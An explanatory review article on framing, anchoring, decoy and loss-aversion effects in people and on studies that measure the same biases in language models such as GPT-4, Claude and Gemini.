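# Framing effects and decision biases in humans and language models

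## The classic decision tasks and what they show about people

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have documented it and other regular departures from consistent choice, usually by giving volunteers short written problems and varying one feature of the text. Besides framing, the best known are anchoring (a number seen beforehand pulls a later estimate toward it), the decoy effect (people choose an option more often when a similar but inferior one is added) and loss aversion (people give a loss more weight than a gain of equal size). In recent years researchers have given the same problems to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have often found shifts in the same direction. Some take this as a sign that the programs have no preferences of their own.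 Others reply that people shift too, and nobody concludes from this that people have no preferences. The argument depends on how large and reliable the effects are in people, which is less settled for some effects than for others.

### The disease problem

The standard example of framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. Program A will save 200 people. Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose A, the sure option. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people will die. Under Program D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.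 Only 22 percent chose C, the sure option, and 78 percent chose D.

A and C are the same program. If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. B and D are also the same: a one-third chance that everyone lives, a two-thirds chance that everyone dies. The match holds outcome by outcome, so no attitude to risk, however cautious or bold, can justify taking A over B and also D over C. Either choice is defensible taken singly, since a person may reasonably like certainty or reasonably prefer a shot at saving everyone. What breaks down is the principle that decision theorists call description invariance, on which preferences should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person happens to read. (Some critics deny that readers take the two versions to mean the same thing.)

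Each student in the experiment saw only one version, so no student could give contradictory answers. Psychologists call this a between-subjects design, and conclusions about individuals have to come from comparing the groups. If the groups were alike to begin with, between 50 percent (72 minus 22) and 72 percent of people would take the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. The data cannot narrow that range. In a within-subjects design, each person answers both versions, so contradictions show up directly, but people may notice that the versions match and answer accordingly.

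Tversky and Kahneman described a case in which people's own answers conflict. They asked 150 respondents to make two choices together. In one, 84 percent preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87 percent preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular answers, which 73 percent of respondents picked, amount to a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular answers, which only 3 percent picked, give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether one wins or loses. When 86 other people saw the two combined gambles already worked out, all of them chose the better one. So the first group chose the worse combination because they had not combined the two choices, not because they preferred it.

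### Why the wording matters: prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained these results with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979 to describe how people actually choose under risk. Its central idea is that people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than as final states such as total wealth or the number of people alive. Each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before, so the difference between $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120. The value curve is S-shaped, flattening in both directions from the reference point, and it is steeper for losses than for gains.

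Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave a formula for the value curve in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. For a gain x, the value is v(x) = x^α. For a loss of size x, the value is v(−x) = −λx^β. They estimated α, β and λ from the choices of 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ, the extra weight on losses, was 2.25.

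The formula predicts the reversal in the disease problem. "Saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so each survivor is a gain. The sure option is then worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and the gamble is worth one third of 600^0.88, or about 93, so the formula favors the sure option. "Die" sets the reference point at no deaths, so each death is a loss. The sure option's loss is then 400^0.88, or about 195, and the gamble's is two thirds of 600^0.88, or about 186, so the formula favors the gamble. These loss figures omit λ, which would multiply both by 2.25 and leave their order unchanged. The reversal therefore comes from the bend in the curve and the shift in reference point. Loss aversion plays no part in this explanation, although people often cite it together with the disease problem.

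The calculation also leaves out probability weighting, the other half of the theory, which holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. With the 1992 estimates, a one-third chance of a gain counts as about 0.34, which changes almost nothing, and a two-thirds chance of a loss counts as about 0.56, which makes the gamble look even better in the second version. More seriously, the exponent comes from choices about money, and there is no strong reason to expect the same curve for lives. The example shows that modest curvature is enough to produce a reversal, but not that curvature explains people's choices. Prospect theory also has no account of error. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, points out that, read literally, it predicts that everybody will take the sure gain and everybody will gamble on the loss,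 but a sizeable minority does otherwise.

### How large the framing effect is

The gap of 50 percentage points in the original experiment was unusually large. Kühberger describes a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with similar problems, in which 63 percent of people chose the sure gain and 41 percent the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. In 2022 DeKay and colleagues tested many small variations on the problem, changing the subject (human lives, animals, crops, money), the numbers, the probabilities, the order of the options and the layout. The gap averaged about 26 points and persisted under nearly all the changes.

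Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, with about 30,000 participants, gave a d of 0.31. A repeat in 2018 corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only positive results, and gave 0.52, although such corrections normally shrink an effect. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) avoided this bias by testing thirteen well-known psychological effects with a fixed protocol on 36 samples totalling 6,344 people and reporting every result. The framing effect replicated, with a d of 0.60 in Kühberger's summary. Whether people took part online or in a laboratory, in the United States or abroad, made very little difference. A later survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries gave almost the same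 figure, 0.61 on a closely related scale.

Framing effects are this robust for risky choices like the disease problem, but not for everything called framing. For messages that try to persuade people by stressing the benefits of doing something or the downsides of not doing it, Kühberger reports effects near 0.10 and inconsistent in direction. Even for risky choices, the framing effect disappeared in a 2001 experiment by James Druckman that described the sure option in full, with 200 people saved and 400 dead. It is unclear whether this happened because the description used both words or because it gave both numbers. Either way, much of the effect seems to depend on mentioning only one side of the outcome.

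### Anchoring

In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 45 percent when the wheel stopped at 65 and 25 percent when it stopped at 10.

The usual measure of anchoring is the anchoring index, the difference between the median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no influence, and an index of 1 means that estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* describes a procedure for measuring it. A calibration group first estimates the quantities with no anchor. The experimenters then use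 the 15th and 85th percentiles of those guesses as the low and high anchors for new participants, so that the anchors are similarly extreme for every question. Typical human values are around 0.4 to 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025). Two other papers that compare models with people use similar human baselines, about 0.49 in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) and 0.61 in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024).

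Anchoring is the most reliable of the four effects. Klein and colleagues tested it with four questions (the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States) and found a larger effect than the original study had. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* gathered 2,601 effect sizes. It found an average difference between high and low anchors of 0.825, on a scale much like Cohen's d, and the effect was still large after a correction for what it describes as extensive publication bias. But the effect varies greatly between studies. It is strongest when people could take the number as a hint, and weaker or absent when the number is random, when people merely happen to see it, or when it measures a different kind of thing from the estimate. The well-known wheel-of-fortune experiment,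 which used a random anchor, is therefore an example of the less dependable kind of anchoring.

A large average effect also need not reflect a stable trait. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, pooled 41 studies with 9,825 participants in which each person answered several anchoring questions. If some people were easier to anchor than others, those who moved most on one question should have tended to move most on the others. The average correlation between questions was only 0.126. This could mean that everyone is about equally susceptible, or that the usual tasks are too noisy to identify those who are more so. In practice, how far an anchor moves a person on one question barely helps predict how far another will move them on the next, even though the average effect across many people is very predictable.

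### The decoy effect

Suppose someone is choosing between a flat with a rent of $800 and a 40-minute commute and another with a rent of $1,100 and a 15-minute commute. They are then offered a third, with a rent of $1,150 and a 20-minute commute. The third flat is worse than the second on both counts, but compared with the first it costs more and has a shorter commute. In experiments with this structure, adding the third option tends to make people more likely to choose the second.

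This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option to a set can never raise the probability that a person chooses one of the options already there. In symbols, P(x | A with z added) ≤ P(x | A), for any option x in the set A and any new option z. Regularity still allows people to choose partly at random, and it allows a new option to take more customers from one rival than from another. Most standard models of choice imply regularity, including those in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the violation in 1982, and marketing researchers then reproduced it many times with tables of product features.

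In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the decoy effect was dependable when people compared options by numerical attributes, but mostly vanished when they saw pictures or experienced the products themselves. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also had little success producing it outside the stylised format. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect needs certain conditions, including that people notice that one option beats the decoy and do not already have a firm favourite. The two sides mostly agree on the facts, and the effect is real but probably narrow. This narrowness matters less for comparisons with language models than it does for retailers, because a model usually receives the options as a short list of numbers in text, the format in which people show the effect most reliably.

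### Loss aversion, and the dispute over its size

Most people turn down a coin toss that would win or lose them the same sum. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment measured how much larger the gain must be for them to accept. The median participant required a possible gain of $61 to accept an even chance of losing $25, $101 for a loss of $50, $202 for $100, and $280 for $150. The ratio of gain to loss fell from 2.44 at the smallest stake to 1.87 at the largest. These results are the source of the common statement that losses weigh about twice as much as gains, a ratio written as λ.

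A cruder way to estimate λ uses a few accept-or-reject questions. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, hold the possible gain at $6 and vary the loss. If someone accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, their threshold is between the two, and averaging 6/4 and 6/5 gives a λ of 1.35. A person who weighs gains and losses equally has a λ of 1.

Three meta-analyses disagree about the average value of λ, the loss aversion coefficient. Brown and colleagues (2024) estimated it at 1.96 from 150 studies, and Walasek and colleagues (2024) at 1.31 from 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif (2025) reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data, keeping only lotteries whose gains and losses were of equal size and were not presented in a set order. They found 1.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion. All three figures come from a summary by Yechiam and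 Tarabeih, and Yechiam is a party to the dispute.

Much of the disagreement is about which experiments should count. If the gambles on offer have gains much larger than their losses, or range in steps from attractive to unattractive, people may place their cut-off near the middle of what they see. The estimated λ will then be high partly because of the gambles chosen, which is a reason to take the lowest estimate seriously. However, restricting the data to one kind of lottery discards most of the evidence, and the 1992 participants, who set their own thresholds for mixed gambles, still asked for gains about twice as large as the losses. In many common set-ups, people behave as though losses count for more than gains, by a factor somewhere between 1 and 2 that depends on the set-up more than the phrase "losses loom larger" suggests. A language model with a λ of 2 would therefore look typically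 human compared with the higher of these estimates but strongly biased compared with the lowest.

### Putting the same questions to a language model

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It writes by drawing one according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numerical parameters, which developers set in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, much of it from the internet and books. After each batch of text, a training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable. The pretraining text almost certainly includes the disease problem and discussions of its results, since the problem is among the most reprinted items in psychology. In post-training, developers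 train the model further on examples of followed instructions, human ratings of its answers, or tasks with checkable results, which shapes how it responds to questions. The parameters then stay fixed while people use the model.

The model draws its answers from probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Near zero, the model gives its most likely answer almost every time, and higher values spread the answers out. Experimenters use this variation as a stand-in for variation between people. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran 100 sessions for each version of a question, with no memory carried between sessions, and treated each session as one participant. The anchoring experiments in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* put each question to a model 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low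 one. Each answer is a sample, and the percentage of samples that pick the sure program takes the place of the percentage of students who did.

Replacing students with samples from a language model is convenient, but it changes what the percentages mean. If 72 percent of students choose A, that is a share of separate people with their own histories, whereas 72 percent of samples is an estimate of the probability that one fixed set of parameters gives A for that exact wording. More samples make the estimate more precise but add no new individuals, so a very small p-value from a thousand samples is no evidence about other models or even about a paraphrase of the question. Researchers disagree about whether to treat the samples as a crowd or as one wavering respondent.

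An experimenter can give a language model both versions of the disease problem in separate conversations, making sure it has no memory of one version when it answers the other. This is impossible with people, and it removes the main weakness of within-subjects designs. If both versions go into a single conversation, the model produces its second answer from text that includes the first, and, like a person, it may make the two answers match.

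### What "goal" and "preference" mean here

Disagreements about whether models want anything often arise because people use "goal" and "preference" in stronger or weaker senses. Minimal senses are enough for the questions that framing raises. A goal is a state of an agent that tends to bring about a certain result across changes in circumstances. For example, someone with the goal of catching a train leaves earlier if it rains and calls a taxi if the bus doesn't come. A preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, or the evaluation behind that choice. These definitions don't require consciousness or feeling, and they don't settle whether any particular model has goals.

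In the disease problem, a student's preference between the programs, in the sense of a disposition to choose, changes with the wording, so there may be no single answer to which program the student prefers. But the student's preference in the sense of an evaluation may stay the same. Presumably nearly all of the 307 students thought it better that fewer people should die, and differed only in how the wording they read led them from that judgment to a certain or a risky option.

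## What language models do on the same tasks

When the wording of a choice changes, language models often shift in the same direction as people, and many shift further. On questions with a correct answer, the larger and newer models mostly avoid the mistakes people make. They also have biases that people lack, such as a tendency to answer "no" to moral questions even when the question is reworded so that "no" means the opposite. Nearly all the evidence comes from models from 2022 to 2025. The newest general-purpose models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all have successors, so the exact figures may not hold for the latest models.

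### The first tests

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, gave 14 of Jacowitz and Kahneman's estimation questions to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Before each question they stated a bound, for example that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles. When the bound was 20 percent above or below the true value, GPT-3 moved its estimate toward the bound on 29 percent of prompts and away from it on 11 percent. When the bound was 50 percent off, those shares were 43 and 11 percent. Between a third and a half of the answers were gibberish, so this evidence is weak. On the disease problem, GPT-3, like the students, took the gamble far more often when the options described people not being saved. When Jones and Steinhardt raised the gamble's chance of success, GPT-3 took it under both wordings.

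They also looked for similar errors in Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Before each programming task, they placed an unrelated function ending in a stray line, such as one that prints "Hello world!". The share of correct programs fell from 33 percent to between 2 and 11 percent, and Codex copied the stray line into most of its answers. The framing effect inspired this test, but copying a stray line has little in common with people's preference for a sure gain.

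In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz published a broader set of tests on GPT-3 that included short written problems and information-search tasks. They found a framing effect on the classic problems and human-like behavior on several of the others, according to Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, however, reported in 2024 that models' errors on such problems were highly inconsistent and mostly unlike human biases.

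### Preferences and beliefs

As models improve, they become more like people on some kinds of question and less like people on others. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama families. Each family was represented by a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and a predecessor. The Claude models were Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2, and the Gemini models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each model answered each of sixteen questions from the psychology literature 100 times, at a temperature of 0.5.

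Six of the questions concern preferences. In one, a person given $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more, while a person given $2,000 chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a choice between ending up with a sure $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure amount in the gain version and gamble in the loss version. The other ten questions concern beliefs and ask for a probability, an estimate or a prediction that can be right or wrong. They cover mistakes such as ignoring how common a disease is when reading a test result, thinking tails is more likely after a run of heads, and anchoring.

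Bini and colleagues counted an answer as rational if it followed standard theory, as human-like if it matched the mistake most people make, and as "other" if it did neither. For the $500 question, they counted an answer as rational only if the model took the sure option in both versions. They classed gambling both times as "other", although those choices are consistent. Few answers fell into that class, so this rule probably had little effect on the results. They also put both versions in a single prompt and told the model to treat each as separate. A model that switched therefore did so with both versions in view, whereas people in a between-subjects experiment see only one.

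On the preference questions, models became more human-like as they improved. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Among the other large models, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each. On the belief questions, models became more rational as they improved. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave mostly rational answers to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. Regressions across all the families confirmed both trends, except that the increase in human-like preference answers with model size was not statistically significant. Compared with GPT models, Gemini models were 23 percentage points less likely to answer the preference questions rationally, and Llama models were 25 points less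 likely to answer the belief questions rationally.

With only six preference questions, a move from one to four could depend heavily on which questions were chosen. Two further experiments, on the six models that can read charts, make the split more believable. In the first, models saw a chart of a series in which each value depends partly on the one before, and forecast the next values. People tend to overestimate how persistent such series are. The smaller models made the same mistake, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the next step about right but, like people, overestimated persistence five steps ahead. Giving the large models the formula behind the series made their forecasts worse, whereas it made no difference to people in the original experiment. In the second experiment, each model saw the price charts of 1,000 stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money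 to invest in each. The larger models' investments depended more on how eye-catching the past returns were than the smaller models' did, and this also drove people's choices.

Bini and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by adding a sentence that told the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second increase was only weakly significant. Telling the model to act as a real-world retail investor lowered the share of rational preference answers by 3.9 points. On three questions that test prospect theory, a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility had no useful effect. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes,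 lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points and raised the share of human-like ones by about 20. One possible explanation is that describing what people do makes the model more likely to do it, even when the description is presented as a warning.

### Gain and loss wording

Chandramouli and Gernand ran the closest recent repeat of the disease problem, using four stories in which 600 units are at risk: people in a disease outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, municipal equipment in a storm, and hectares of land in a wildfire. Each story has a gain version and a loss version, and offers a sure option that saves a third of the units and a gamble that saves all or none. The chance of success is one in three in two of the stories and a range from 10 to 50 percent in the other two. Six models answered each version of each story 30 times, in fresh conversations at a temperature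 of 1.0 and without writing any reasoning first. The table compares their choices with two human results from the original disease problem and its successors.

| Who chose | Sure option, gain wording (%) | Sure option, loss wording (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 |
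| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 |
| Students in the 1981 experiment | 72 | 22 | 50 |
| People in the 1999 meta-analysis | 63 | 41 | 22 |

Chandramouli and Gernand computed the gaps before rounding. All six models show a larger gap than the human average, and four show a larger gap than Tversky and Kahneman's students did. With gain wording, the models are close to unanimous, which people never are. Llama 4 Maverick comes close to the all-or-nothing switch that a literal reading of prospect theory predicts, a switch that no group of people shows.

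In other conditions, a model could open two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. The cards described details such as the cost, timing and side effects of each option. With four cards, the gap fell to between 4 and 10 points for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. It was still 32 points for Llama 4 Maverick, and it was 66 for GPT-4o-mini, slightly more than with no cards. The smaller gaps may not mean that information made those models less sensitive to wording, because most of the cards counted against the gamble. The models already chose the sure option almost every time under gain wording, so more reasons to choose it could raise that rate only under loss wording. This would shrink the gap even if the wording mattered as much as before. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that the cards may favor the safe choice. They also gave the four original stories to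 198 students. The gap was 19 points for decisions that students made after opening at most one card, but this is only a rough guide because the gain stories always came first and covered different topics from the loss stories.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) made a better-matched comparison with humans in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* by giving the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The conversational models, which answer more or less directly, were considerably more sensitive than people to gain and loss wording. The reasoning models, which have had training in mathematical reasoning, were hardly sensitive to it. Neither group chose much like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the human pattern, and its choices had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's. The consistency scoring is a little strict. A chooser gets full marks by taking a gamble in the gain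 version exactly as often as they reject it in the loss version. This suits someone who cares only about average payoff, but a person who dislikes risk in both versions loses marks without contradicting themselves.

The wording has little effect on some models, at least on the option they pick. For *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 answers in late September and early October 2026 from Jev, a model that its developer, TypeSafe AI, sells for fast automated decisions. Jev picks one of a set of options and gives a probability for each, but writes no text. On the original framing problem, it chose the sure option in all 500 answers under gain wording and in 97 percent under loss wording, a far smaller drop than among Tversky and Kahneman's students. On a rewritten version, it chose the sure option every time.

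Jev's probabilities were much less steady. On the original problem, loss wording raised the probability of the gamble by about 34 percentage points, the same direction as in humans. On the rewritten problem, it lowered the probability by about 11 points, so the direction of the effect depended on the story. Wording usually didn't change which option was most probable, but a company that acts on Jev's answer only when the answer's probability is above some threshold would still get different results from different wordings.

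In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose ran classic experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The prompts either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and they used either the textbook story or an invented one in which fictional logistics failures replaced the disease. The framing effect appeared when the prompt named the experiment, and it was larger on the invented story. This result doesn't hold for all models, since the six that Chandramouli and Gernand tested shifted by 27 to 79 points without being told what the test was. But the same prompts can affect one model and not another, and a prompt that mentions "framing" may produce the effect it is supposed to measure.

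### Framing in advice, medicine and war

Framing also covers descriptions of a single feature, such as calling meat 75 percent lean or 25 percent fat, which psychologists call attribute framing. Negative wording in attribute framing usually makes the thing described less attractive, whereas loss wording in the disease problem makes people more willing to gamble.

The best-known medical example is about surgery for lung cancer. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports on a study by Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier in *NEJM AI*. They had GPT-4 answer as 500 different clinicians, each with a specialty, gender, years in practice and location. GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75 percent of answers when the outcomes were given as survival rates, but in 12 percent when they were given as the equivalent death rates. This gap was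 63 points, compared with 34 among physicians in earlier research. GPT-4 showed bias on nine of the study's ten problems. The exception was base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common a disease is. GPT-4 calculated the probability of disease correctly about 94 percent of the time for both a common disease and a rare one, a task on which clinicians do badly. This fits Bini and colleagues' finding that the large models of that period did well on problems about beliefs but answered like humans on problems about preferences. The older Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect on the surgery problem, and on some other problems its bias was the opposite of the human one.

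Changing the simulated clinicians' specialty or experience made no significant difference to the answers, so the 500 clinicians are closer to 500 samples from one model than to 500 doctors with their own habits.

Attribute framing also affects newer models, though more mildly. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 situations in health, finance, education and careers, and consumer law, in which someone asks whether to take a risky step. One version of each situation gave the chance of success, such as 60 percent, and the other gave the chance of not succeeding, 40 percent. Seven models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered yes, no or uncertain. The answer differed between the two versions in 32.4 percent of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.63 percent. Most changes were from "yes" to "uncertain" or from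 "uncertain" to "no" when the prompt gave the chance of not succeeding. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63 percent of cases, followed by GPT-5 in 33 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 23 percent.

The models ran at temperature 0. In a follow-up with repeated runs, answers differed much more often between the two wordings than between runs of the same wording, so random variation doesn't explain the result. Rewriting the probabilities into one standard form before asking the question cut the changes from 34 to 7 percent. No human group answered the same questions, so it isn't clear whether people would change their answers more or less often than the models did. *FramingQA* (2026), a set of questions in law, medicine, finance and instructions for robots, reports similar results for open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Some had moderate average accuracy but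 almost no consistency, because they answered a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether a story's subject matters as well as its wording. Payne wrote new stories that could not have been in the models' training data and ran each version 25 times on five models: GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its reasoning mode. Each story offered a safe, a moderate and a risky option with the same average payoff. The figures are more mixed than Payne's conclusion that military stories produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. In a border dispute, the share of answers that matched the rival's move rather than negotiating rose from 33 percent under gain wording to 75 percent under loss wording. In a crisis at sea, it rose from 45 to 75 percent. A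 dispute over a trade route showed no clear effect. Among the civilian stories, a business merger also showed almost none, and a career change reversed the human pattern, with 42 percent choosing the safe option under gain wording and 87 percent under loss wording. The largest effect came from a sports story, in which the share choosing the riskiest option rose from 1 to 86 percent.

The sports story isn't a clean test of framing, because its two versions describe different situations. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach who is 15 points behind gains almost nothing from a safe play, so gambling is good tactics, and the switch doesn't show that a model treats two descriptions of one situation differently. Payne's versions generally change the situation along with the words, so they test whether models take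 more risks when they are losing. Prospect theory predicts this behavior, but it is a less serious fault than inconsistency. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in purely mathematical form, without a story, the effect disappeared.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested the most models, 82 from 11 families, with 20 answers to each prompt. In both prompts, every living human must choose A or B. The first states that those who choose A will survive, and that those who choose B will die if fewer than half of people choose B. The second states that those who choose B will die if more than half choose A, and that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. The consequences are the same except in an exact tie. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of answers to the first prompt and 68.8 percent of answers to the second. Mistral's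 models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's moved only from 25 to 35 percent. The Claude models declined to choose in about a quarter of answers, but otherwise always chose A under one wording and B under the other.

Wang and Zhang had no human group. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, so the 20 answers each model gave to each prompt are largely repeats, and the sample is better counted as 82 models than as 3,280 answers. Each prompt also states something that the other leaves the reader to infer. As in the disease problem, much of the effect may come from mentioning only one side of the outcome.

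### Anchoring

In 2024, Gaurav Suri and colleagues tested whether language models use the same rules of thumb as people and found anchoring in GPT-3.5. According to Imperatrice and colleagues, Suri's team also found that GPT-3.5 was sensitive to attribute framing and sometimes mistakenly rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone.

Later results suggest that anchoring depends on whether the model knows the answer. In Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B had an anchoring index of exactly zero on general knowledge questions, where people typically score about 0.5. On invented quantities, such as figures for a made-up commodity, its estimates moved almost as far as the anchors did. Bose points out that this could be reasonable, since the anchor is the only information available about an invented quantity, whereas a model that already knows the height of a real mountain doesn't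 need it. GPT-3's behavior in 2022 fits this account, since it knew the facts poorly and moved toward the anchors. People move toward an anchor even on familiar subjects, such as the population of a large city, while a model that knows the figure does not.

An irrelevant number is a harder test, because there is no good reason to use it. Imperatrice and colleagues adapted a 2006 study by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, in which dice rolls influenced criminal sentences. They gave Jev a shoplifting case, told it the total of two dice, from 2 to 12, and asked for a sentence between 3 and 9 months, 500 times for each total. The average sentence was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9. In the human study the averages were 5.28 and 7.81 months, a difference about eight times as large. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because Jev's sentence is an average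 over all the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Its confidence was low throughout, meaning that the probabilities were widely spread, which keeps the average near the middle of the scale whatever the total. Still, the dice should have had no effect, and with 500 answers for each total there is little doubt that they had a small one.

### Decoys and other context effects

There is less work on the decoy effect. The summary of the main study, *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025), gives the direction of the effects but not their sizes. Xie and colleagues asked several GPT models to choose among described options and tested four ways in which an added option can change a choice. In the attraction effect, which is another name for the decoy effect, an inferior option makes the one it resembles more popular. In the repulsion effect,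 it makes that option less popular. In the similarity effect, a new option of equal quality takes choices mainly from the option most like it. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes the one now in the middle more popular. The models showed all four effects, though under somewhat different conditions than humans do. The effects also appeared when Xie and colleagues asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons instead of a choice.

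Without effect sizes, though, it is impossible to tell whether models are more or less prone to these effects than people.

### Thirty biases at once

Researchers who run single experiments may publish only the tasks on which models look human, and testing many biases with one method reduces this problem. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) chose the 30 biases that the management literature discusses most. For each bias, they wrote a pair of templates that differ only in the part meant to trigger it. For anchoring, one template asks a manager what percentage of a resource to allocate, and the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87 percent. GPT-4o filled in the templates with 200 business situations, which gave 30,000 tests, and the researchers ran all of them on 20 models at temperature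 0.

Their score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If one version gets a rating of 5 and the other a rating of 3, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. A positive score means the answers shift in the same direction as people's, and a program that chooses at random scores zero on average. The mean over the 20 models was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. Most of the other biases also had positive means, and each of the 30 appeared in some models. On average, the models strongly reversed two human tendencies, which are to stick with the way things are and, among investors, to sell winning shares too early and hold losing ones too long.

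Models differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show, and they differed more on some biases than on others. For framing, nearly all the models scored between 0.29 and 0.53, and only the smallest, with one billion parameters, scored well below that range. For loss aversion, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about zero, GPT-4o scored 0.62, and one model from Microsoft's WizardLM series scored 0.73. The evidence that language models in general are prone to framing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are loss-averse. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and how biased it was, whereas Bini and colleagues found opposite trends for preferences and beliefs. The two results may be compatible, since opposite trends could cancel out in an overall score. Malberg and colleagues did not give the tests to people, so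 there is no human score to compare with a figure such as 0.41.

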